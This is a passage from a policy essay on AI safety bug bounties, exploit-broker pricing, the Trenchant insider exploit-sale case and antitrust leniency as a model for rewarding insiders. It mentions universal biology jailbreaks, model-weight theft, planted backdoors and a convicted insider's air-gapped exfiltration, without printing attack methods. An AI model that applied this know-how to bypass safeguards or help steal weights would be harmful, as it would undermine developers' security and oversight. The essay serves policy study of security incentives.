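| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak on biology questions | $50,000, up from $25,000 (July 2026) | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, private jailbreak programme | A new jailbreak that works on a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 (2026) | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |
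| Google, AI products | A harmful action by a flagship product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses (October 2025) | Expert Insights |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | A severe, consistently reproducible safety or abuse flaw, with proposed remedies | $7,500 (March 2026) | SecurityWeek |
| Google, model theft | A way to steal a confidential model | $5,000 (October 2025) | Expert Insights |

Google's award for model theft looks much too low. A researcher who worked out how to copy a confidential model would earn at most a quarter of the basic award for making a flagship product misbehave, even though the theft could not be undone. The criteria that Google (2023) published also require an attack to extract the exact weights or architecture, so a close approximation earns nothing. An outsider capable of such an attack would have other potential buyers.

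Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for AI vulnerabilities as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than they did for most of those flaws, and four paid less. None offered a higher top award for AI flaws than for conventional ones.

Maximum awards are also a poor guide to what researchers receive. According to the Forum post, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports when the post's author checked, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thought the most likely explanation was that the products were already fairly robust, but also considered it possible that few people knew of the programme or that OpenAI was defining valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish the reports it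 has accepted and rejected.

Anthropic pays only for the first complete report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. A researcher who suspects that others are close to the same discovery therefore has good reason to report it at once.

### What must stay secret

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest placed all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, and participants in the ongoing Bio Bounty must sign one too. Anthropic's public bounty is less restrictive. It supports researchers' right to publish, but they may not tell anyone that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for that permission, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

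The case for keeping an ordinary software flaw secret weakens once the company has fixed it. But a universal jailbreak for biology may never become safe to publish, because a variant could work on the next model or on a competitor's. That risk justifies withholding the prompt, but it less clearly justifies withholding the fact that someone succeeded or how long the developer took to respond.

A 2023 Rethink Priorities report warned that private bounties could suppress evidence of danger, because people who would have probed the models anyway and published their findings would have a financial reason to keep them private. It recommended announcing a disclosure policy in advance and, in its preferred design, publishing every submission that the organisers judged safe to release. Palisade released its contest submissions as an open dataset, which was easier because they came from test environments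 and contained no instructions for making a weapon.

Secrecy terms can also stop researchers from warning another company with the same weakness. Anthropic says in its rules that it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. OpenAI mentions no such exception in its short public description of its biology agreement. A participant whose prompt also worked on a rival's model would want to know before signing whether they could tell the rival.

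### What legal protection the developer promises

Testing someone else's system can look like breaking into it, and researchers who report a flaw identify themselves to the company. In an invented example, a researcher sees a 30 per cent chance of earning $7,500, which is worth $2,250, and a 1 per cent chance of a legal dispute costing $300,000, which has an expected cost of $3,000. They will leave the system alone. At the awards in the table, even a remote legal threat can outweigh the money. A safe harbour costs the developer little and removes much of that threat. Without one, careful researchers are the most likely to stay away, while criminals will attack with or without permission.

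Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and only 18 per cent of those that did not. Many policies were vague about the law. Of the policies that did not mention AI, 36 per cent told researchers to comply with legal requirements, but only 9 per cent named a specific law.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. Researchers must do no more than is needed to prove a flaw exists, keep no data, leave other people's accounts alone and make no threats. They may not demand payment as a condition of disclosure. These conditions make it harder for an extortionist to pose as a researcher after getting caught. But Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, which makes the promise less valuable to a researcher who has embarrassed the company.

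A developer cannot bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test touches, but it can state that testing within the rules is authorised. This matters because liability under US computer-crime law depends largely on authorisation. Anthropic promises in its clause not to sue, but does not explicitly say that the testing is authorised. The clause also doesn't mention account bans, which are a concern for people who study a model through an ordinary customer account.

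A developer's promise not to sue researchers should cover more kinds of research than its bounty pays for. Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks of Claude, and it is unclear whether the safe harbour in the same document protects researchers who test them. The developer refuses to pay for jailbreaks chiefly because of cost and the difficulty of fixing them, but these reasons do not justify keeping the right to sue people who report jailbreaks in good faith.

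### Paying for evidence of a compromise

All of these awards are for showing how something could go wrong. None of the reward categories that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list for these programmes covers evidence that something has already gone wrong, such as stolen weights offered for sale or a backdoor that someone else planted. A private programme could include such a term without outsiders knowing. All three companies also keep some discretion to pay for reports outside their lists, but a witness who has to rely on that discretion will put q close to zero.

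Some existing bounty rules, however, exclude certain compromises. Anthropic excludes "compromises involving an insider" from rewards. The phrase appears in a list with phishing and physical intrusion, so it is probably meant to stop researchers from bribing or tricking staff to demonstrate an attack. But as worded, it also denies a reward to an outsider who discovers that a contractor has been copying files. OpenAI lists the reporting of security incidents separately from its bounty. TechTarget reported that OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, excluded attacks that used stolen or leaked credentials. A researcher who found an employee's password on a criminal forum could therefore expect no reward for showing that it worked.

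A developer could add an award for evidence of compromise with few new procedures, but it would have to change the standard of proof. Someone who sees weights for sale can't give the developer an attack to reproduce. They might have a sample of the weights, and a few thousand consecutive numbers would be enough for the developer to check against its own copy. For a backdoor, the trigger would be enough, since the developer could test it. A report of a secret loyalty would need an investigation, so the terms might provide a small payment for a credible lead and the rest if the investigation confirms it.

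The legal terms would also need to change. A rule against keeping any data would prevent a witness from holding the sample that proves the theft, so the safe harbour should let them keep a small one solely to report the theft. US law may leave a developer little choice about excluding residents of sanctioned countries, though doing so would shut out some of the people best placed to see stolen weights in use. The award should also be a published, fixed sum. Anthropic's present rules bar a witness from asking for payment before sharing their evidence, so without a published sum they would have to share it without knowing what, if anything, they would be paid.

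## Competing with people who buy exploits

Publishing a fixed sum also lets people compare it with what others would pay. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a widely used product can report it to the product's vendor, sell it to criminals, or sell it to an exploit broker who resells to governments. These buyers want different things, so comparing their prices can mislead.

### What each buyer wants

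A vendor wants to repair the flaw and normally pays once, for the first report that lets its engineers reproduce it. Most payments are small. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports a median of $800 on HackerOne, the largest bounty platform.

A broker wants a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to break into a device or take data from it. The most valuable exploits rely on zero-days, flaws the vendor doesn't know about. Brokers don't tell the vendor about the flaw, because a fix would make the exploit useless. They also want to be the only buyer. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers $10,000 to $9 million for complete attacks or "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. A researcher who sells on those terms gives up the vendor's bounty.

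Exclusivity is hard to enforce because the seller can keep a copy of the exploit, but payment in stages helps. The buyer pays part of the price once tests show that the exploit works, and the rest in instalments for as long as it keeps working. A seller who secretly resells the exploit or reports the flaw to the vendor makes an early repair more likely, and so risks losing the remaining instalments.

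Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has suggested that researchers report fewer flaws in banks because those flaws are worth more to criminals, whereas stolen social media logins fetch little. Sridhar and Ng did find that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other sectors, when the median programme received four, but this may also be because banks have fewer flaws to find.

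Exploit brokers can have ties to criminal groups. In February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker. It also sanctioned a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang for supporting the broker's owner. Kim Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that the gang had attacked American hospitals.

### What brokers advertise

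TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) collects several buyers' public price lists as of early 2026. The table compares some of Crowdfense's prices with an Operation Zero offer reported by SecurityWeek, a record Google payment reported by ForkLog, and the top reward in a Google table reproduced in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim, while a one-click attack needs the victim to open something.

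| Buyer | What it pays for | Top price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense, broker | Zero-click control of an iPhone | $7 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense, broker | Zero-click control of an Android phone | $5 million | TrendAI |
| Operation Zero, broker | A complete attack through the Telegram messaging app | $4 million (March 2025) | SecurityWeek |
| Crowdfense, broker | One-click control of a device through the Chrome browser | $3 million | TrendAI |
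| Google, bounty | A five-flaw attack on Android | $605,000 (paid in 2022) | ForkLog |
| Google, bounty | Running code on its most sensitive servers | $101,010 (July 2024) | Wang and colleagues |

For Android, the broker's top advertised price is about eight times Google's record payment of $605,000, but the advertisement hardly commits the broker to paying it. Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for control of a phone in 2023, but only $2.5 million by March 2025, according to *Russian zero-day seller is offering up to $4 million for Telegram exploits* (2025). CPO Magazine suggested that the firm may never have meant to pay anything close to $20 million. SecurityWeek reported that its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said rival brokers were probably paying more than their public lists showed, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

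Some of the broker's premium pays for extra work. A vendor can fix a flaw from a short demonstration, but a government customer needs a tool that works reliably on many devices and keeps working after software updates. The premium also has to compensate the seller for legal risk and for the discomfort of not knowing whom the tool will be used against.

Brokers want only a few kinds of flaw. TrendAI found that Crowdfense pays much less for flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet, than for other exploits. An intruder trying to reach an AI developer's files would be more interested in that equipment than in a Telegram exploit, so the developer's bounty for its own systems has to compete with the lower end of Crowdfense's price list. Phone exploits still matter because an attacker could use one on an employee, but Apple or Google would pay the bounty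 for those.

### Whether a higher bounty brings more reports

At the prices vendors already pay, bounties look like good value. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome reports, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox reports. Those reports accounted for 28 per cent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. According to Network Computing, they found that rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with roughly $500 a day for one more developer on a browser security team. One developer would be unlikely to find as many flaws, though the comparison leaves out the time that staff spend reading reports.

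Paying more may not bring in many more reports. Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 observations, to relate the number of valid reports a programme received each month to its average bounty. They estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, which means a 10 per cent higher bounty goes with 1 to 2 per cent more reports.

At that rate, extra reports are expensive. Suppose a developer buys 100 reports a year at $1,000 each, and doubling the bounty brings in 20 per cent more. It then pays $240,000 for 120 reports instead of $100,000 for 100. Each additional report costs $7,000, because $100,000 of the $140,000 increase goes to people who would have reported anyway.

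Sridhar and Ng thought their estimate was probably too low, because they could not control for how serious each flaw was. Serious flaws earn higher bounties but take longer to find, which makes high bounties look less productive than they are. HackerOne's managers told them that newcomers care little about the size of a bounty because they want experience and exposure, while the best researchers care more because they have other opportunities.

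Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, analysed serious flaws separately. In July 2024 Google raised the top award in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Their study compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after and covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities. Across all vulnerabilities the elasticity was 0.21, close to Sridhar and Ng's figure, but for flaws in the most sensitive tier it was 7.2. Google received about six of these in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after. Two Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same showed no significant increase.

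The average payment for a top-tier flaw rose from about $7,400 to $16,600. Google was spending roughly $53,000 more a month for three more top-tier flaws, or about $17,600 for each additional one, which is a low price for a flaw with global impact. The exact elasticity is very uncertain because the estimate rests on few cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in top-tier flaws remained.

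Experienced researchers moved towards the flaws that now earned higher rewards, and a small group of very productive newcomers joined. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the newcomers had left other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, had found signs of such movement in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then fell. In its tenth week, a typical programme received about 40 per cent as many as in its first. Rewards rose as flaws became harder to find, but not by enough to offset the difficulty. The paper estimates that each time the number of flaws a researcher had found in one programme doubled, the expected payoff from continuing there fell by about 27 per cent. Across all programmes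 together, the expected payoff rose by about 14 per cent with each doubling, so it made sense for researchers to move on.

In their regressions, each new programme launched in a month was associated with at least 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng objected that causation could run the other way, because companies might join HackerOne when existing programmes are doing well. They used the number of recently publicised data breaches to isolate launches that had some other cause, and found no significant effect. Their data are better but come from a platform that was recruiting researchers quickly. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, draw on a small pool of people who can test model safeguards, so competition among them could still matter.

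A developer with money for larger bounties should therefore spend most of it on the few flaws that could let someone steal or alter a model, and leave ordinary awards unchanged. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, found that outside researchers tend to discover different kinds of flaws from the ones attackers exploit. So the developer's records of real attacks are a better guide to which flaws deserve large bounties than the reports it already receives.

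Major software changes also attract researchers. Maillart and colleagues recommend pointing researchers to these changes and temporarily raising rewards when they appear. The obvious time for an AI developer to do this is when it releases a new model or agent. A developer can also get some reports just by publishing a policy on how it receives them. In a HackerOne survey cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter of 1,698 top researchers had withheld a flaw for fear of legal liability because the company had no such policy.

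### The Trenchant case

All of this research concerns outsiders, but insiders sell exploits too. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing the company's tools and selling them to a Russian broker, which the Treasury later identified as Operation Zero. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) describes how the sales worked, based on court documents.

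Williams approached the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell his first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet, so he copied the code to a portable hard drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. He signed a separate contract for each tool. The broker paid after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

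In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised higher prices for phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a contract for $2 million, which matched the advertised amount. Public price lists evidently influence some real deals. But his contracts promised up to $4 million for at least eight components, and he received only about $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

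Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reported that, according to the US Treasury, the broker Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams recognised code he had written in use by a South Korean broker, and kept selling. A seller who agrees to exclusivity gets no promise in return about where the exploit will end up.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. It opened an investigation and had Williams oversee it. The investigators found no intrusion, but they did find that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee, whom the company later dismissed. Colleagues told that employee he was suspected of leaking exploits, which he denied. Zetter suggests that Williams may have been diverting blame, though the court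 documents do not address this.

In June 2025, while the FBI was already investigating, Williams agreed to sell another tool for $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000. Days after delivering it, he met FBI agents. In a July interview, he told them how a thief would probably have taken the code, describing the method he had used himself. He confessed in August, when agents confronted him with the evidence. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and a later order required him to pay $10 million in restitution (Zetter, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*).

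Williams admitted causing a loss of $35 million, about 27 times what he received, so Trenchant could have afforded to outbid the broker for him alone. But the company did not know which employee to pay. If 50 people could have copied the tools, matching the promised $4 million for each of them would have cost $200 million, and any of them could have taken the money and sold the tools anyway.

A reward for confessing would have had little more effect without leniency. Each of the two charges carried up to ten years in prison, and confessing would have made punishment certain. By staying silent, Williams could still collect the remaining instalments and had some chance of escape. He still chose to sell in June 2025, when that chance must have been shrinking fast.

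Paying for information might have worked better on the buyers' side. Somebody at Operation Zero, at the South Korean broker or among their customers could have passed Trenchant a sample of the code. They might have known the seller only as John Taylor, but the sample would have shown which tool was missing and narrowed down who had handled it. Even a $1 million reward would have been much less than the loss, if it had come early enough. Brokers could come to treat such rewards as another source of income, so the terms would have to exclude anyone who had arranged the purchase.

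### What buyers would want from an AI developer

A buyer might pay for at least three things: a way into a frontier developer's systems, its model weights, and a way past a model's safeguards. There seems to be no public price list for weights or safeguard bypasses comparable to Crowdfense's, so what follows is inferred from how the exploit market works.

States would pay for a way into a developer's systems because it could lead to weights, research or the chance to plant a backdoor. Criminals might pay for the same access to extort the company. For this kind of access, a bounty competes directly with other buyers, because any copy the researcher keeps is worthless once the developer has repaired the flaw. The bounty can be lower than a broker's price, as long as it exceeds what the broker's offer is worth to that researcher after allowing for delay, missed instalments and legal risk. Sanctions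 lower that value further, since an American who deals with Operation Zero now risks breaking the law. OpenAI's top security award of $172,000 may already be enough for many researchers, though probably not for someone with no scruples and a tested route to the weights.

Bidding for a model's weights after they have been stolen is close to useless. A foreign laboratory or an unscrupulous rival might pay a great deal for them, up to the cost of obtaining a comparable model another way. The developer cannot disable the stolen copy, and a thief who returned one copy for a reward could sell another. Paying the thief in instalments for as long as no copy surfaced would help only against careless buyers, because an intelligence service would keep its copy hidden. An open offer to buy back stolen weights might also encourage thefts. The developer should instead spend the money on reports of flaws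 that would allow a theft and on rewards for witnesses who can reveal one.

A buyer of weights would also have reason to keep the insider in place. Unlike exploits, stolen weights can't be disabled by a patch, but they become outdated as the developer trains better models. The buyer would naturally pay for the first copy and then for each new model, much as Operation Zero paid Williams for support. Each further delivery would give colleagues and monitoring systems another chance to detect the theft.

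Developers probably face little competition from buyers for most safeguard bypasses. A fraudster can look for a free jailbreak or use an openly available model with weak safeguards, and will not pay much for a method that may fail after the next update. A bypass for biological weapons could be worth far more to a terrorist group, but few researchers would knowingly sell them one at any price, so OpenAI's $50,000 award in this area mainly has to make the search worth a specialist's time. Researchers may be more tempted to publish a jailbreak for the credit than to sell it, and a developer can offer credit too by publicly naming people who report jailbreaks to it.

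### How cheap AI-made exploits change prices

In 2026, AI models became able to find serious software flaws and write working exploits for them with little human help, often for far less than a specialist would charge. Nearly all the evidence on bounties is from before then. Wang and colleagues collected their data before the release of AI bug-hunting tools, which they expect to change the economics dramatically.

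Common flaws should become cheaper because more people can supply them and each is likely to last for less time, since someone else's AI may find it too. Suppose a government values an exploit at $100,000 a month, and there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody else finds the flaw and the vendor repairs it. The exploit lasts 20 months on average and is worth $2 million. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the average life falls to five months and the value to $500,000. A buyer would also defer more of the price to later instalments, leaving the seller to bear the risk of an early repair. The lower price and later payment both make a prompt, certain bounty more attractive compared with a broker's offer.

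Flaws that survive repeated AI searches could become more expensive. Broker prices rose over several years as phones became harder to break into. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) reports that the broker Zerodium set a record that year by offering $2.5 million for an Android attack, and Crowdfense now offers twice that. If vendors use AI to remove the easier flaws before release, only a few may remain, and governments that depend on exploits will bid against one another for them. The price in between is the hardest to predict because it depends on whether vendors or attackers make better use of the same models.

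A bounty that made sense for human researchers can become wasteful once AI models can do the searching. If an outsider can find a flaw with $200 of computing, a $5,000 award will attract many people running the same search. The developer will pay one of them but have to read every report. It would do better to run the search itself before each release and reserve large awards for flaws its own models missed. Raising those awards may also bring in more additional reports than the older studies suggest, because a researcher who has run out of hours can still rent more computers.

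The price of recruiting an insider may move differently from the price of exploits. While exploits are cheap and defences are still catching up, a buyer has less reason to risk recruiting an employee. Once the developer has fixed most of the vulnerabilities AI can find, recruiting someone with legitimate access may again be the easiest way to get the weights, and the buyer can spend its former exploit budget on that person.

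## How antitrust leniency works and what it has achieved

An insider who sells a developer's secrets needs a buyer, and each then holds evidence against the other. The same is true of the members of a cartel, a secret agreement between rival companies to fix prices, divide up customers or keep newcomers out. Competition authorities exploit this by offering leniency to members who confess. According to the OECD, 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its competition survey now have a leniency programme.

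### Why cartels can break from inside

Companies in a cartel can't act without witnesses, as a lone fraudster can, because they need one another to keep prices high. If one member keeps its prices low, customers switch to it and the others cannot keep theirs high. They also can't rely on a contract, because no court would enforce it. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that every member is therefore tempted to offer secret discounts while the others charge the full price. Members deter this by monitoring one another and threatening a price war, which works only while they expect to keep making money together.

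A cartel member that has attended the meetings and checked its rivals' sales has evidence that can prove their part in the offence as well as its own. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, says that leniency depends on this and that economists noticed it only recently. The authority doesn't have to find the evidence itself if it can persuade one member to hand it over.

For centuries, prosecutors have traded reduced sentences for testimony, but usually case by case and with suspects they had already caught. A leniency programme makes the offer in advance to anyone who meets its terms. It can therefore reach cartels that no authority has discovered, and it may discourage companies from forming new ones with partners who might report them. Spagnolo compares leniency programmes to the published promises that Italy used against the Sicilian Mafia and the Red Brigades. He adds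 that this kind of incentive suits cartels because the offenders are managers trained to weigh costs and benefits.

### From discretion to a published promise

The US Department of Justice introduced its first leniency policy for cartels in 1978. Prosecutors kept so much discretion that a company could not predict what it would get for confessing, and very few applied. In 1993 the department made full immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel that nobody was investigating. A company could also get immunity after an investigation had begun if it was the first to report and the department did not yet have evidence likely to convict.

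The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, followed the same sequence a few years later. Spagnolo's account of the four policies suggests that predictable terms matter a great deal.

| Policy | What the first company to report could expect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1978 | Leniency at the prosecutors' discretion | Very few applications |
| US, 1993 | Automatic immunity before an investigation; possible immunity after one had begun | More than ten times as many applications |
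| EU, 1996 | An uncertain reduction at the Commission's discretion | Few useful reports |
| EU, 2002 | Almost automatic immunity for information that let the Commission open an investigation | About a tenfold rise in the rate of applications |

Penalties also rose in both places over these years, so the new terms cannot fully explain the results. The two changes probably reinforced each other, since better evidence from applicants helped prosecutors win heavier sentences, which gave other companies more reason to apply.

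The 1993 policy also gave immunity to an applicant's directors, officers and employees if they cooperated. In the United States, individuals can be prosecuted for price-fixing. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person, and a $100 million fine for a company. Without this immunity, the managers who knew most about the cartel would have had the strongest reason to stop their company from reporting it. Since 1994 an individual has also been able to apply alone. This does not protect the company or its other managers, so a company has to worry that its own staff will report the cartel, as well as its partners.

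A company that has just found signs of a cartel seldom has enough evidence to prove it. The department can give the company a marker, which holds its place in the queue for leniency while it gathers evidence. JD Supra reports that since 2022 an applicant has had to identify itself to get a marker, and that the marker covers only the conduct the applicant describes. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, who heads US criminal antitrust enforcement, urged companies to ask for a marker before finishing their internal investigation. A company that waits until it is certain may lose its place to another cartel member or, since the department began offering whistleblower awards in 2025, to one of its own employees.

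*Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (Price and Burnham, 2022) reports that the 2022 changes to the policy were the first since 1993. The current policy, set out in *7-3.000*, a chapter of the US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, requires a company to report promptly once it discovers the offence. This condition punishes companies that withhold what they know. It could also deter confessions, because a company that has already hesitated for some months may decide that it no longer qualifies and has nothing to gain by confessing.

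The US gives immunity to only one company. The Commission also gives smaller reductions to later applicants whose evidence adds enough to the case. When Spagnolo wrote, the Commission let ringleaders apply as long as they had not forced others to join, whereas the US policy excluded them. Including ringleaders helps because nobody in the cartel can then trust even its organiser. It also reassures companies unsure whether prosecutors would see them as ringleaders. But an American jury might not believe a ringleader who testified against the people he recruited.

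### A race between two companies

An invented example shows how giving immunity only to the first applicant puts pressure on a cartel. Two companies, Ash and Birch, fix prices together, and each expects to gain another €15 million from the cartel. There is a 10 per cent chance that the authority will catch them without help and fine each €100 million. If both stay silent, each therefore faces an expected fine of €10 million and expects to come out €5 million ahead. If one reports first, it pays nothing and the other pays the full fine. If they report on the same day, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay €50 million.

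| Result for Ash | Birch stays silent | Birch reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ash stays silent | +€5m | −€100m |
| Ash reports | €0 | −€50m |

If Ash is certain that Birch will stay silent, Ash should stay silent too. But if Ash sees some chance, r, that Birch will report, silence is worth 5(1 − r) − 100r, in millions of euros, and reporting is worth −50r. Reporting is better once r exceeds 5/55, or one in eleven. Ash therefore has reason to report if it merely suspects that Birch has similar doubts about Ash, even if it doesn't believe Birch has a guilty conscience.

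The pressure to confess disappears if the authority gives immunity to every member that confesses, whatever the order. Ash could then stay silent, wait to see whether Birch reported, and still get immunity by confessing the next day. Waiting would never leave either company worse off than confessing first, so neither would have a reason to go first.

A discount for the second company has a similar but milder effect. If the second to report gets 40 per cent off, Ash would pay €60 million for coming second, and it would report only if it thought the chance of betrayal was above one in seven, rather than one in eleven. In return, the Commission gets a second witness, which may be worth having when the first applicant knows only part of what happened.

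If the authority has more than a 15 per cent chance of catching the cartel on its own, the expected fine exceeds the €15 million gain, and each company should report regardless of what it expects the other to do.

### Unprofitable or merely unstable

A cartel needs to be both profitable and stable to survive, and Spagnolo distinguishes two ways for an authority to deter one. It can make the cartel unprofitable, so that companies expect to lose money by joining, or unstable, so that each company does better by breaking the agreement even though all would gain if everybody kept to it.

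The fine would have to exceed €150 million per company to make the cartel between Ash and Birch unprofitable, because each stands to gain €15 million and has a 10 per cent chance of being fined. At €100 million the cartel is still profitable, but it lasts only if each company is about 91 per cent sure that the other will not report it. This is why Spagnolo argues that leniency can deter cartels with much lower penalties than ordinary enforcement would need. This is also why he prefers giving all the benefit to the first company to report, which puts each member's interests as far as possible in conflict with the group's.

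He describes a second way in which leniency can undermine the agreement. A member that secretly cuts its prices normally fears a price war, and a fine if someone later exposes the cartel. If it reports the cartel on the day it cuts prices, it escapes the fine. It may also face a milder price war. Partners endure the losses of a price war in the hope of restoring the cartel afterwards, and a conviction makes restoring it less likely, at least where repeat offenders face heavier penalties.

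In Spagnolo's model, an authority could go further and pay the first company that reports, using the other cartel members' fines. If fines were high enough, this would deter every cartel without any inspections. The payment must not exceed those fines, or companies could take turns reporting one another and share the profit.

Massimo Motta and Michele Polo had reached different conclusions in 2003, in the first model to treat cartels as continuing relationships. They found that leniency was worth offering even to companies already under investigation. Leniency weakens deterrence by lowering the total penalty, but it also makes cases quicker to win and frees staff to look for other cartels, and these benefits tend to outweigh the lost deterrence. Their model also implied that leniency would have no effect unless companies under investigation could use it, and that the order of reporting should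 not matter.

The last two conclusions depend on the assumption that a company can't be convicted of belonging to a cartel once it has left, and so would have nothing to seek immunity for. Spagnolo used the same assumption in his first model, later dropped it, and now calls it rather unrealistic. Motta and Polo's case for accepting late applicants doesn't depend on it in the same way, and both the US and EU programmes accept them on stricter terms.

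### Whether there are fewer cartels

Officials usually defend leniency by pointing to the cases it has produced. In 2005 Scott Hammond of the US Justice Department said that cooperation from applicants had cracked more cartels than all the department's other tools combined. *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization* (Chang and Harrington, 2009) cites figures showing that the European Commission granted full or partial leniency in 45 of the 50 cartel cases it decided from 1998 to 2007. Leniency reduced the average fine per cartel by almost 40 per cent, from €199 million to €123 million.

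More convictions do not prove that there are fewer cartels. Convictions can rise because the authority is catching a larger share of cartels or because companies are forming more of them, and nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Spagnolo notes that a programme that deterred every cartel would produce no convictions. He believes that leniency works, but says the increase in cases doesn't show it.

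Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, devised an indirect test for deterrence by working out how the number of newly discovered cartels should change over time if leniency improved both detection and deterrence. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority finds 10 per cent of them a year. If leniency doubles that share, discoveries should immediately rise from 10 to 20 a year. If deterrence then reduces the number of cartels to 50, discoveries should fall back to 10.

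Miller compared this pattern with all US cartel indictments and similar charges from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries rose immediately after the 1993 reform and then fell quickly. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, says they returned to about their earlier level. Miller still found the immediate rise after accounting for the department's budget, the size of fines and the tendency of its caseload to move against the economic cycle.

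The rise is good evidence of better detection. The later fall is weaker evidence of deterrence, because that inference depends on discovered cartels being similar to undiscovered ones. Cartels that were about to collapse anyway may have been the first to confess, leaving the strongest ones in place. In the example, the number of cartels could also have dropped to 50 because convictions closed old ones, even if companies were forming new ones as fast as before.

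Europe's first programme appears to have achieved less. In *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009), Steffen Brenner used data from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the 1996 policy had made collusion harder. Chang and Harrington point out that those years do not capture the effect of the 2002 reform. Brenner was therefore testing a programme with uncertain rewards and, by later standards, low fines. One would expect his result from a policy resembling the American one of 1978, and it doesn't contradict Miller's. Preliminary work by Gordon Klein and Jun Zhou in 2010 and 2011 produced more favourable results for the EU's programme.

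In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. Participants are paid to act as rival companies that set prices over many rounds and may agree to fix them. Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent found in 2008 that leniency reduced the number of cartels. Maria Bigoni and colleagues also found fewer cartels under leniency, but those that formed charged higher prices.

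*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni et al., 2012) compared three policies in an experiment. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices within them, partly because participants reported cheating partners to punish them, even at a cost to themselves. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Participants exposed cartels systematically only when the experimenters paid them a reward for reporting, and prices then fell. Excluding ringleaders from leniency did not change how many cartels formed, but it raised prices.

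Leniency can reduce the total overcharge even when the surviving cartels charge higher prices. If it halved the number of cartels and the rest overcharged by 20 per cent more, the total overcharge would fall by 40 per cent. The experiments are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size, because participants risk small sums and cannot go to prison.

### How leniency can weaken other enforcement

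Most of the theory assumes that an authority looks for cartels as hard after introducing leniency as it did before. Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, thought this assumption was almost certainly wrong, because leniency cases take up staff who would otherwise work on cases without an informant. They quote a 2007 description of the Commission's cartel department, which had about 60 staff for 50 cartels while more applications were arriving.

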